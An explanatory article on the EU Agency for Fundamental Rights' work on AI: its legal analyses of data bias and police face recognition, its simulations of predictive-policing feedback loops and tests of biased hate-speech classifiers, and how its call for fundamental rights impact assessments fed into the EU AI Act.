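# The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights on artificial intelligence

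## The agency, its powers and its legal studies

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is an EU advisory and research body based in Vienna. It provides the EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, with evidence and advice on rights such as privacy, equality and access to a court. Since 2018 it has also studied artificial intelligence, beginning with legal papers. It later interviewed people who build and use AI systems, for reports published in 2020 and 2025, and tested algorithms itself for a 2022 study. Its publications are not legally binding, so any influence it has on AI depends on the quality of its evidence and whether lawmakers use it.

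The Council, which represents the member states' governments, created the agency by Regulation 168/2007. The agency opened in March 2007, replacing the Vienna-based European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia. For the agency's first fifteen years, the Council also set five-year lists of the themes it could work on at its own initiative. The last list, for 2018 to 2022, included data protection but left out judicial cooperation in criminal matters, although the agency was increasingly interested in police technology. Regulation 2022/555 abolished the list and added police and criminal justice cooperation to the agency's remit, which still excludes foreign and security policy. The agency now sets its own work programmes, and its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2026) compares its 2025 results with one of these programmes.

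A Management Board adopts those programmes and appoints the director. Each member state names one independent member, the Council of Europe (the separate human rights organisation in Strasbourg) names another, and the European Commission sends two representatives. The current chair, Aristoteles Constantinides of Cyprus, began a term of two and a half years on 25 October 2026 (FRA, 2026). Two directors have overseen the work on AI. Michael O'Flaherty, an Irish human rights lawyer who held the post from 2015 to 2023, stressed that AI is made by people, who make mistakes, so anyone facing an automated decision should know about it and be able to contest it. Sirpa Rautio, previously head of Finland's Human Rights Centre, took over in 2024. Under Rautio, FRA has called the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a milestone but warned that its broad definitions could create loopholes.

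FRA's powers are roughly those of a research institute with privileged access to lawmakers. It collects data, runs surveys, commissions legal research in every member state and publishes an annual Fundamental Rights Report. Since 2016 it has also hosted the Fundamental Rights Forum, an occasional gathering in Vienna of officials, campaigners, researchers and companies. It can issue formal legal opinions on laws and proposals, but once a bill is before the EU legislature, it may do so only if the Parliament, the Council or the Commission asks. Confusingly, FRA also uses the label "FRA opinion" for the numbered recommendations it makes without any request in its ordinary reports, as in the collection from its *Fundamental Rights Report 2018* (2018).

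The influence of a formal FRA opinion depends on who receives it. In 2018 the EU asked FRA about biometric data in identity cards and, according to Biometric Update's *European Fundamental Rights Agency balks at adding more biometric modalities*, the agency advised leaving fingerprints out. The following year the legislature passed a regulation making two fingerprints compulsory. The Court of Justice of the EU struck that regulation down in 2024, but only because the legislature had used the wrong legal basis. The judges found that the fingerprint requirement's interference with privacy and data protection was justified. FRA offers an expert interpretation of what a right permits, but other competent readers can reach a different one.

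The agency cannot hear complaints from individuals, investigate a company or a police force, or fine anyone. It also may not say whether an EU act is lawful or whether a member state has broken the treaties. Someone wrongly flagged by a face recognition system must go to a national court, a data protection authority or an equality body. EU laws have given FRA some advisory seats, including under the AI Act and in the EU's travel authorisation system, but no power of enforcement.

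### The Charter and the AI Act

FRA assesses AI against the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. The Charter always binds the EU's own institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. The articles that recur in the agency's work on AI protect private life (Article 7), personal data (Article 8), expression (Article 11), assembly (Article 12), non-discrimination (Article 21), good administration (Article 41) and an effective remedy before a court (Article 47).

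A measure interferes with a right when it limits what the right protects. Scanning the face of a passer-by is an interference even if the system finds no match and deletes the image a second later. An interference does not violate the right if it meets the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. A law must provide for it, it must leave the essence of the right intact, and it must serve a genuine aim of general interest or protect the rights of others. It must also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim about as well. Proportionality means that the gain must justify the harm to the people affected, even where no less intrusive measure would work.

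A French case shows how the necessity test applies. In May 2020 police in Paris detained a person, HW, for organising a demonstration without prior notice and for disobedience, and HW refused to let them take identification data. The Court of Justice ruled that police may collect such data only where strictly necessary, according to *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data* (2026), a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. A general belief that the data might one day be useful would not meet that test. Police may not demand the data systematically, and they must give clear reasons, without which the criminal penalty for refusing is invalid.

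*Bias* is an algorithm's tendency to produce outputs that put certain groups at a disadvantage. *Discrimination* is a legal finding that someone was treated less favourably, or put at a disproportionate disadvantage, on a protected ground such as sex, ethnic origin or age, without legal justification. If a screening program recommends 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 20 of 200 female applicants (10%), it appears biased. Whether this is also discrimination depends on what produced the gap and whether the employer can show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A program may also disadvantage people with old telephones without breaking equality law, unless having an old telephone is linked to age or ethnic origin.

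The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has been in force since 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. It sorts AI by risk and bans some practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Most of its duties fall on high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for recruitment, asylum and policing. Lighter transparency duties cover uses such as chatbots and synthetic images, and most remaining applications face few new obligations. The Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop a system and place it on the market or put it into service, and deployers, who use it under their own authority. If a company sells face recognition software to a police force, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer.

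### Discrimination through data

FRA's first paper on the subject, *#BigData*, appeared on 30 May 2018, five days after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, began to apply. It covers discrimination in data-based decisions and starts from how predictive algorithms are made. Developers give a program records of past cases and their outcomes. The program finds which features go with which outcome and applies the pattern to new people. If the past outcomes reflect unequal treatment, the program will reproduce it, even if nobody intends to discriminate.

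Deleting the protected characteristic does not solve the problem, because other features, called proxies, can stand in for it. Without the column for sex, the recruitment program still has data on career breaks, part-time work and choice of degree, which together may identify most of the women in the file. Deleting the column also makes the program harder to check, since an auditor without information on sex cannot easily compare its results for women and men. Data protection law restricts the collection of several kinds of sensitive data, including ethnic origin, so an employer may be unable to prove either bias or its absence.

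That autumn, FRA's *In Brief* (2018) condensed the practical advice. The first step is to check the quality of the data. The agency then recommended openness about the data and logic behind an algorithm, to help people contest decisions, and an assessment of the algorithm's effects on fundamental rights, with attention to proxies. It also wanted statisticians and lawyers, as well as computer scientists, to review algorithms. The argument establishes a mechanism and the law that applies to it. It does not estimate how many European employers or authorities were running such programs in 2018, or how many of the programs were biased, and those figures could not have been derived from Article 21.

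FRA's June 2019 paper *Data quality and artificial intelligence* addresses what a buyer or user should check when assessing data quality. It distinguishes errors of representation from errors of measurement, a distinction borrowed from survey research. An error of representation occurs when the data cover the wrong people. For example, a model trained on social media posts will have little data about people who never post. An error of measurement occurs when the data cover the right people but record something other than what the user wants to measure. Police files, for instance, record the crimes police know about, so a program trained on them predicts recorded crime rather than all crime.

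From this FRA drew up questions for anyone about to rely on a dataset:

- Where do the data come from, and who is responsible for collecting, maintaining and distributing them?
- What information do they contain, and does it suit the purpose of the algorithm?
- Whom do the data cover, and which groups do they under-represent?
- Is information missing, or available for some people only in part?
- What period and what area do the data describe?

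The questions are basic, and a statistician would ask them anyway. They are useful because a procurement officer with no training in machine learning can put them to a supplier, and it is important to know if the supplier cannot answer. They work less well for finding measurement errors. A dataset can have a known origin, full coverage and no gaps, and still accurately record the decisions of prejudiced officials. To find that out, somebody has to examine what the algorithm does with the data.

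FRA applied similar reasoning in related fields. Its 2018 guide on unlawful profiling updated a 2010 guide because much profiling now starts from computer analysis of large datasets, according to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. During the pandemic FRA published bulletins on fundamental rights across the EU. The May 2020 bulletin dealt with contact-tracing apps, where the legal questions were whether people could freely decline to use them and how much data the apps gathered. The annual Fundamental Rights Reports have covered AI mostly under data protection, which had its own chapter in the 2018 edition. The latest, FRA's *Fundamental Rights Report* (2026), came out on 11 June 2026. Its focus chapters, according to Åbo Akademi University's *FRA Fundamental Rights Report 2025*, cover illegal and harmful content online, housing, the exploitation of workers from outside the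 EU, and the application of the Charter, with none devoted to AI.

### Face recognition, 2019 and 2026

Mistakes with biometric data, which describe a person's body, are more serious because people can't change their faces. FRA began studying biometrics through the EU's databases for borders, visas and asylum. According to Biometric Update's *EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reports on risks of biometric IT systems*, FRA's 2018 study of these databases found benefits, such as tracing missing migrant children, as well as risks to fair treatment in asylum procedures. Five years later, the agency still considered the systems' effect on rights "partly unknown", according to Biometric Update, and proposed an independent reviewer for them.

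Police use of face recognition was relatively new when FRA published *Facial recognition technology* on 27 November 2019. The agency said there were few examples in the EU, though several police forces were running trials. The paper focuses on live face recognition, in which software compares people passing a video camera with a database of images. It is chiefly legal analysis, but the team also interviewed experts and practitioners in selected member states, as Molnar, one of FRA's legal researchers, notes in the slides *Facial Recognition Technology in the context of law enforcement and fundamental rights*.

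Much of the reasoning depends on the difference between verification and identification. In verification, a person claims an identity, for example at an airport gate, and the software compares their face with one stored image. In identification, it compares a face with many images to find out who the person is. FRA held that identification is more intrusive and so must meet a stricter test of necessity and proportionality. Live identification in public places is the most intrusive, because it processes the faces of all passers-by without their consent, and the police have reason to look for almost none of them.

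FRA considered other rights besides privacy and data protection. Unequal error rates raise concerns about non-discrimination. Children's faces change quickly, which makes comparisons with older images less reliable. People who suspect that cameras can identify them may stay away from a meeting or a march, which affects freedom of expression and assembly even if the police never act on a match. The rights to good administration and an effective remedy are also at stake, because people who don't know that a system flagged them can't ask for the reasons or challenge them.

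FRA's analysis of errors started from the fact that facial recognition software never gives a definite answer. The software calculates how similar two faces are, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system raises an alert. A high threshold misses more wanted people, and a low one flags more innocent passers-by. The false positive rate is the share of innocent passers-by whom the system flags. Even a very low rate can produce many false alerts in a crowd. Germany's interior ministry reported that in a police trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the systems recognised over 80% of the volunteers they were looking for, with a false alert rate below 0.1%. Around 90,000 passengers use the station on a normal day, so a rate of 0.1% would produce about 90 false alerts daily. If five wanted people also came through and the system recognised four of them, only four of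 about 94 alerts would be correct.

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. FRA pointed to evidence that accuracy varies with sex, skin colour and age. If one group's false positive rate is three times another's, that group will face three times as many false alerts for every thousand members who walk past, whatever the officers intend. FRA advised that false alerts be kept to a minimum and that police treat everyone they stop because of an alert with dignity.

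The agency did not call for a ban on facial recognition. *FRA Looks into Facial Recognition Technology* (Riehle, 2020) reports that it wanted a clear and detailed law to determine when processing facial images is necessary and proportionate, and to distinguish verification from identification. FRA thought live use was defensible in exceptional cases, to fight terrorism and other serious crime or to find missing people and victims. It considered use at demonstrations the hardest to justify, and could scarcely imagine the technology being necessary and proportionate there. On FRA's reasoning, even an urgent need to find people in a violent crowd would not settle the matter, because the cameras would also scan the peaceful majority, and fear of the cameras would keep some of them at home.

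FRA published a further report, on remote biometric identification, on 30 September 2026. FRA's *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes* explains that the term covers any identification of people at a distance by comparing their bodily features with a database, and that face recognition is the most common form. *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*, an article in the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas, also mentions voice recognition.

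Seven years earlier FRA had found only scattered examples, but it now reported "a growing number" of member states using the technique or considering it. Italy had switched on real-time face recognition by the day after the report came out (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*). The AI Act now bans real-time remote identification by police in publicly accessible places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects of listed serious crimes. These exceptions are close to the ones FRA had thought defensible in 2019. Article 26(10), reproduced on myctrl.tools, sets separate limits on systems that search recorded footage. Police may not use them in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime or a genuine threat, and if the competent authority refuses permission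 they must stop at once and delete the associated personal data.

The new study also uses a different kind of evidence. FRA (2019) relied partly on other people's figures, and for public opinion it cited an American survey in which 56% of respondents trusted law enforcement to use face recognition responsibly. This time FRA's researchers combined legal analysis with interviews, a public survey and observation of police at work. FRA's 2024 research plan named six countries (France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands), while Interempresas counts seven in the finished report. FRA's data protection notice for the project describes the survey as small in scale and the observers as non-participants. Such fieldwork can show what officers do with an alert, which legal analysis alone cannot. But a few countries selected for their use cases are a poor basis for statements about all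 27 member states, and officers may be more careful while a researcher is watching.

The two studies largely agree on substance but differ in how firmly FRA states its demands. The agency now wants a comprehensive legal basis with defined purposes, independent oversight and a fundamental rights impact assessment, all in place before any police force deploys a system. On demonstrations, the newer language is if anything milder. FRA asks for "limits on identifying participants in peaceful assemblies or political gatherings", whereas in 2019 it could hardly conceive of a case where identifying them would be justified. This need not be a retreat, since strict enough limits would have the same effect. Oversight may be the harder demand to meet. FRA's study of police data protection in every member state, published on 9 October 2026, found problems with understanding of the rules, compliance and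 effective supervision.

Legal analysis worked well for the questions that law can settle. By 2019 FRA could set out which rights a facial recognition camera at a march would affect and what conditions a police force would have to satisfy, when hardly any force in the EU was using one. This is a considerable advantage over methods that have to wait for harm to happen. But legal analysis could not establish how often the harm happens. That requires counting scans, alerts, mistaken stops and successful complaints, and breaking the counts down by group. FRA admitted in 2019 that detailed studies of the technology's impact were lacking. Its analysis of biased data has the same gap, because a proxy that could disadvantage women in principle may do so in nearly every recruitment program or in very few.

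## Tests of algorithms for crime prediction and hate speech

FRA commissioned a team of data scientists and lawyers, led by Rania Wazir, to build algorithms and test under controlled conditions whether they treat groups differently. Legal analysis can explain how such differences might arise, but it cannot measure them. FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) covers two experiments, one on software used to decide where police patrol and one on software that detects offensive language. The team built its own versions because it could not examine the real ones. Companies usually keep the workings of such software secret, and crime records with exact places and times are hard to obtain in the EU.

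### Feedback loops in policing

A feedback loop occurs when a system's predictions shape the data later used to update it. Police see more crime where they patrol, so a program that sends patrols to a district adds to that district's crime records, which then seem to justify sending more patrols. In a runaway loop, the program ends up sending nearly all patrols to the same place, regardless of how crime is actually distributed.

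In an invented example, two districts have equal amounts of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. The police have 20 patrols, and each finds one crime per round wherever it goes. If the police divide the patrols in proportion to the records, 12 go to A and 8 to B. The records become 72 and 48, so the split stays at 60:40. If the police instead send all 20 patrols to the district with more recorded crime, the records become 80:40 after one round and 100:40 after two. If the police start again from 60 and 40 with the proportional rule, and residents of each district also report 10 crimes per round, the records become 82 and 58 after one round. A's share falls from 60% to 58.6%, and after ten rounds it is still about 54.7%. Public reports do not depend on where the patrols went, so they slowly correct the error.

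FRA's simulation worked on the same principle but had more components. It simulated crimes in a fictitious city. Victims and witnesses reported some of them, patrols detected others, and both kinds entered the police records. An algorithm used the records to predict crime, the police moved their patrols accordingly, and the cycle began again. In each run the team fixed the true distribution of crime, the reporting rate and the chance that a patrol would notice a crime in its district, so only the distribution of patrols changed.

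The crimes were synthetic, but some of the settings came from real statistics. The team based a reporting rate of 20% on German and Spanish surveys of crime victims and used Berlin's car theft records for 2019 to set the initial patrols. It assumed that about a third of all crimes entered the records and that a police visit made detection five times as likely. It chose the fivefold figure to keep the results easy to interpret, so the speed of the simulated feedback loops doesn't show how fast they would develop in a real city.

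The first simulation had two districts with equal crime, with 20% of patrols starting in one and 80% in the other. When the police followed the recorded proportions, the split stayed at 20:80. The team then replaced that rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method, and every patrol was in the second district after about 40 weeks. Even when crime and patrols both started evenly divided, naive Bayes eventually sent every patrol to one district. Each district ended up with all the patrols in five of ten such runs, which took 75 weeks in some cases and more than 400 in one. Because the districts did not really differ, naive Bayes had amplified random variation.

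FRA is inconsistent about whether a feedback loop requires machine learning. It writes in one passage that only machine learning may produce one, but the same chapter reports runaway loops under the proportional rule too, when true crime differed between districts and the public reported little or none of it. The technical annex supports the second account and concludes that machine learning speeds the process up. One would also expect loops under the proportional rule because a patrol finds more crime per visit in the district that has more, so that district's share of the records keeps growing, even beyond its share of the crime.

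When true crime was nearly equal in the two districts but residents of one reported it more than twice as often, the district with less crime could receive most of the patrols. When nobody reported crime, patrols tended to gather where it was easiest to see. This could plausibly cause errors in a real city, because street offences are far more visible than tax fraud.

A second simulation used a more complex algorithm, published in 2011 by a team that included a co-founder of the American company PredPol. The algorithm assumes that one crime makes another nearby more likely, as with earthquakes. The simulated police concentrated on the areas with the highest predictions. In a city of 25 areas with equal crime, predictions rose over a simulated year for the five areas with the worst past records and fell for the others. A feedback loop still formed when the past records matched the true crime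 rates exactly. A police dataset could therefore satisfy FRA's entire 2019 checklist on data quality and still start a feedback loop, because the loop results from how the program collects new data.

The team also tried ways of slowing the loop:

- **More public reporting.** Higher reporting rates supply data that the patrols have not influenced.
- **Regularisation.** A mathematical penalty keeps predictions from becoming extreme, though too strong a penalty would make them useless.
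- **Downsampling.** The program gives each detected crime only a certain probability of entering the data, to offset the extra detections in heavily patrolled areas.

FRA found that correcting the historical data alone did little and that combining techniques was the most promising approach. It reported "some success" for regularisation but gave no figures for how much each technique helped.

These results show that a feedback loop can arise under stated conditions, but not that the police in Berlin or anywhere else have one. FRA's program allocated patrols automatically, whereas officers in a real force decide whether to follow a prediction. They might break the loop, but FRA warned that they might also trust the program too much or take its output as confirmation of their prejudices. The closest real-world support FRA cites is a study of victim surveys in Bogotá, which also found that unequal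 reporting biased crime predictions.

The simulated districts had no residents, so the experiment could not measure discrimination, which would depend on who lived in the over-patrolled district and what the police did there. Concern about discrimination is reasonable, since in FRA's 2019 survey 22% of people who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority had been stopped by police in the previous year, compared with 13% of others. The same mechanism also applies outside policing. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, so it cannot detect its credit model's mistakes about them.

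### Crime prediction under the AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence solely by profiling that person or assessing their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Systems that assess someone's risk of offending on more than profiling alone count as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in those that keep learning after release.

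Programs that predict where crime will happen generally fall outside both the ban and the high-risk category, because they do not assess individuals. The Dutch police system CAS, for example, divides the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and colours them by risk. FRA had noted the gap in the Commission's 2021 proposal, where the rule on feedback loops covered some police systems but not place-based ones. The rule the EU adopted still largely excludes the kind of system in which FRA demonstrated feedback loops.

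### Harmless sentences and offensive speech

Online platforms now rely heavily on software to find hate speech. Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it acted on in early 2022, it had found 96% before any user complained, up from 38% four years earlier. Errors affect rights because missed hate speech can drive its targets offline and wrongly deleting posts restricts expression.

FRA's team built three models each for English, German and Italian. The word-count models give each word in a post a weight and ignore word order. The embedding models represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning, and pass these lists to a neural network. The BERT models adapt a language model that Google released in 2018, which represents each word based on the words around it. The embedding and BERT models start with associations learned from large bodies of other text.

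The team trained all nine models on social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. The English set contained about 92,000 tweets, labelled by crowd workers. The German set contained about 42,000 tweets from two research collections. The Italian set contained around 40,000 posts from a larger collection of Facebook and Twitter posts labelled by Amnesty International Italy's volunteers.

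To test for bias, the researchers wrote templates such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]" and filled the gaps with terms such as "Muslim", "Buddhist" or "European". They produced over 7,300 English sentences and about twice as many in each of the other languages, which need masculine and feminine forms. Roughly half the sentences were offensive. Because only the identity term changed within a template, any difference in the scores came from that term. A false positive was a harmless sentence that a model classified as offensive.

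In English, the average false positive rate was 60% for terms linked to Muslims, 51% for "gay" and 38% for "Jew". For many other groups it was very low. In German, "refugee" had the highest rate, and "Muslim", "foreigner" and "Roma" each led to errors on at least a third of harmless sentences. The Italian models did worst, with average rates of 66% to 85% for terms linked to Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians.

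The simplest template stated a person's religious identity. For each language, the table averages three models' estimates of the probability that such a statement is offensive. Where there are feminine and masculine forms, the feminine result comes first. The models classified a sentence as offensive if its probability exceeded a threshold, such as 50%.

| "I am …" | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
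| Buddhist | 11% | 18% / 18% | 30% / 30% |
| Christian | 5% | 18% / 21% | 43% / 34% |
| Jewish | 33% | 19% / 18% | 47% / 67% |
| Muslim | 72% | 21% / 23% | 90% / 78% |

The averages combine widely different results. Two of the three English models gave "I am Jewish" a probability below 10%, while the BERT model gave it 86%. At a threshold of 50%, only the BERT model would have flagged the sentence. None of the German models would have flagged any of these statements.

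Such errors occur mainly because words like "Muslim" appear disproportionately often in the offensive posts in the training data. Researchers may have searched for those words when collecting hate speech. A word-count model then gives "Muslim" a large weight, and a sentence as short as "I am Muslim" has few other words to offset it. More advanced models reduced some of these errors but added others. The English embedding model, for example, had a higher false positive rate for "Jew" than the word-count model, so some of the bias must have come from the ready-made embeddings. The team also used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. The English BERT model gave "I am a lesbian" a 95% probability of being offensive, almost entirely because of the word "lesbian".

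The same associations helped the models detect real hatred. The English models missed only 11% to 20% of the offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews, but about half of those about most other groups. The Italian BERT model rated a call to kill all Africans as almost certainly offensive and the same call about Europeans as almost certainly not offensive. Single words could also mislead a model. In English, "Kill all Europeans" scored 73% for offensiveness, and adding the word "Love" at the end lowered the score to 45%.

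Gendered nouns also affected the results, but in no consistent direction. The word-count models produced almost the same results for masculine and feminine terms. The Italian embedding model wrongly flagged 63% of harmless sentences with masculine terms and 55% of those with feminine ones, while the Italian BERT model flagged 27% and 40% respectively. The German results followed the same pattern, but those from the embedding model are less reliable because it classified only 48% of ordinary test posts correctly and its results varied greatly when the team retrained it.

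To test the effect of dialect, the team used real English posts instead of invented sentences, with software estimating how likely each post was to contain African American English. The word-count model's false positive rate rose from 3.8% among the posts least likely to contain the dialect to 6.2% among the most likely. The other two models showed similar increases. FRA did not conclude that this was bias against Black authors, because it did not know the authors' ethnic origin and dialect software is unreliable on short texts. The researchers found no comparable tools for dialects in the other languages.

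The English models correctly classified 93% to 94% of real test posts but only 70% to 76% of the invented template sentences. Even the worst false positive rate in the dialect test, which used real posts, was below 7%. The templates isolate the effect of a word well, but a false positive rate of 60% on them does not mean that a platform deletes 60% of harmless posts about Muslims. Platforms use different models, and human reviewers may correct a wrong flag before it has any effect. FRA accepted that its results might not apply to other systems. Outsiders cannot remedy this weakness while companies keep their systems closed.

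Later work has come closer to deployed systems. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 groups. The systems gave markedly different scores to identical content, with especially large gaps for certain groups. At least some of the systems must therefore have treated groups unequally, years after BERT. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the result cannot establish how the models of late 2026 behave.

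### What FRA recommended

The 2022 study makes six recommendations. The first is to assess algorithms that affect people, both before use and regularly afterwards, since a single test before release would miss a feedback loop that takes 40 weeks to form. The agency also wanted a clear legal basis for collecting sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias, with safeguards on storage and access. It called for mandatory discrimination assessments of hate speech detection and similar language systems, and for companies to share the necessary information with oversight bodies.

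FRA asked legislators to close gaps in equality law, which protects people against discrimination on some grounds more widely than on others. It advised equality bodies to hire specialists and work with data protection authorities. It also recommended funding language tools in all official EU languages, creating a shared collection of data for bias testing, and giving researchers better access to data and computing power. The experiment firmly supports the language recommendation, since all three English models clearly outperformed their German and Italian counterparts.

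### Hate speech that moderators missed

FRA's next study, *Online content moderation* (2023), examined posts on Reddit, Telegram, X and YouTube that were still online after the platforms' own moderation. It covered Bulgaria, Germany, Italy and Sweden, and the research institute RAND Europe led the work. Researchers searched for keywords that might indicate hatred and collected almost 350,000 posts and comments from January to June 2022, according to the press release *Online hate*. Human coders then assessed about 400 random posts from each country.

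Coders judged 53% of the 1,500 posts in FRA's results hateful. Of the hateful posts, 47% were direct harassment. Women were the main targets on every platform and in every country, and the abuse included incitement to sexual violence. Reuters reported that there were almost three times as many hateful posts about women as about people of African descent. Comparisons with Jews and Roma are harder because, according to RAND Europe's *Online hatred in the EU*, the researchers looked for hatred of Jews only in Germany and Sweden, and of Roma only in Bulgaria and Italy.

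The 53% figure covers only posts that matched the keywords, so it does not mean that half of what people write on these platforms is hateful. It is also not a failure rate for moderation, because the researchers did not count posts that platforms had already removed. FRA used a broad definition of online hatred and did not assess whether the posts were illegal, so some may have been lawful speech that the platforms had no duty to delete. The study does show that a lot of material that human readers considered hateful remained online.

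The human coders did not always agree or feel sure, and there is no common definition of online hate speech for them to apply. FRA discussed their uncertainty and consistency in part of its report and recommended clearer rules on which online hatred is illegal. Such disagreement also affects automated detection, because the models learn from human labels.

Limited access to data constrained this study, as it had the 2022 one. FRA chose the four platforms partly because researchers could access their data, and it could not obtain any from Facebook or Instagram. It asked the Commission to ensure that independent researchers can use platform data without burdensome procedures, so that they can study both the lawful posts that platforms wrongly remove and the hatred they leave online.

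## From the agency's advice to the EU AI Act

The closest match between FRA's advice and the AI Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 requires certain deployers to work out whom a high-risk system could harm, and how, before they use it. FRA had called for a wider duty in *Getting the Future Right*, the report it published in December 2020 after about 100 interviews on the use of AI. Most of the organisations it spoke to had checked their systems for technical faults and data protection problems but paid little attention to other rights.

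### How the duty became law

The 2020 report recommended that the EU legislature consider compulsory assessments covering the full range of fundamental rights. Public bodies and companies would carry them out before using any AI system, repeat them regularly where appropriate, and publish the results as far as possible.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no such duty. It treated AI largely as a matter of product safety, so most obligations fell on providers. Deployers had to follow the instructions, monitor the system and carry out a data protection impact assessment where privacy law already required one. This approach is weak because a provider cannot foresee every use. For example, the same face recognition software has very different effects at an office door and at a demonstration.

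The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 did not require deployers to assess how high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights. Parliament's position of June 2023 required this assessment from nearly all deployers of high-risk systems outside critical infrastructure. They would also have had to consult representatives of the people affected, as far as possible, and not use a system if they could not produce a plan to reduce its risks. In the final negotiations, Parliament and the Council kept the assessment but removed the other two requirements from the article.

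| | FRA, 2020 | Parliament, 2023 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Public bodies and companies | Deployers in all high-risk areas except critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems, with critical infrastructure exempt |
| When | Before use, then regularly where appropriate | Before first use, and again after relevant changes | Before first use, with updates when the deployer considers that something has changed |
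| What becomes public | Results, as far as possible | A summary from public authorities and some large companies | A summary from public authorities, except in policing, migration, asylum and border control |

The credit and insurance systems are those that assess people's creditworthiness or set risks and prices for life and health insurance. According to the amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the assessment must cover:

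- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, in light of the provider's information
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

The deployer must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It does not have to wait for the authority's approval.

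Article 27 is much narrower than FRA wanted. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI must carry out an assessment, but a supermarket using the same software need not. The supermarket's applicants have some protection, because Article 9 requires the software's provider to identify and manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life. But the provider may not know that the supermarket interviews only the top five people on the list.

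### Evidence of FRA's influence

The Commission used FRA's work to describe the risks of AI. Its February 2020 white paper on AI cited the agency's 2019 study of facial recognition when discussing biometric identification, and the impact assessment published with the 2021 proposal cited *Getting the Future Right*. However, the proposal left out the assessment that FRA had recommended as a remedy four months earlier.

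Others had asked for such assessments, some before 2020. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, proposed a human rights assessment for AI in 2018. The Commission's expert group on AI recommended one in April 2019, as did the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights a month later. Mantelero later analysed Article 27 in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). The idea of such assessments is older still in business regulation, and his *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) relates the AI Act's version to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

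In November 2021, while the bill was before Parliament and the Council, more than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, called for deployers to carry out and publish assessments. In September 2023, during the final negotiations, more than 100 academics signed an appeal to keep Parliament's version. Parliament's clause agrees with FRA's advice, but Parliament may have taken it from the campaigners instead. As an official EU body, FRA plausibly made the demand more respectable, though this is hard to prove.

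FRA asked for a clear definition of AI in 2020 and warned in 2023 against narrowing it. The Act's definition is broad, but it follows one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, as FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission then tried to exclude some established statistical methods. FRA objected that simple systems can also discriminate, citing its 2022 tests of algorithms.

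### Four steps for an asylum tool

FRA divides an assessment into four steps: describe the system, identify the people affected, assess and mitigate the risks to their rights, and judge whether the use is necessary and proportionate. One use it studied is software that infers an asylum seeker's origin from their speech. Germany's asylum authority has used such software since 2017. The figures in the following example are invented.

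An authority records a short sample of each applicant's speech. The software compares it with recordings of known dialects and estimates where the applicant comes from. A full description of the system also covers how officials use the estimate, because an estimate that only prompts another interview question affects the applicant much less than one filed as evidence of lying.

Suppose 1,000 applicants say they come from country A, and 900 of them do. Of those 900, 800 speak the majority dialect and 100 speak a minority dialect that is rare in the training recordings. The authority should also look for people whose speech the software may misclassify for other reasons, such as those who grew up in exile or have a speech impairment.

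The software wrongly contradicts 60 of the 800 majority speakers (7.5%) and 30 of the 100 minority speakers (30%). It also contradicts 80 of the 100 applicants whose claims are false. Of the 170 claims it contradicts, 90, more than half, are true. The supplier could truthfully advertise that its software recognises 90% of genuine applicants, although minority speakers face four times the majority's risk of a wrong result. The errors threaten the right to asylum, protection against return to serious harm, and non-discrimination. Applicants who never learn of the result also cannot challenge it.

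The authority then has to judge how serious these risks are. Mantelero's 2026 guidance, which is advice for EU-funded researchers and not official EU policy, offers one method. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and does not average the results. A low risk to privacy therefore cannot offset a severe risk to the right to asylum.

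The authority could reduce the risks by showing applicants the result, letting them respond, and having a linguist check every claim the software contradicts. If the linguists corrected two-thirds of the 90 errors, 30 genuine applicants would still have a false result against them. More would if the linguists deferred to the software. The developers and users of AI whom FRA interviewed for its 2025 report relied heavily on human oversight, but the agency warned that such oversight cannot be the only safeguard.

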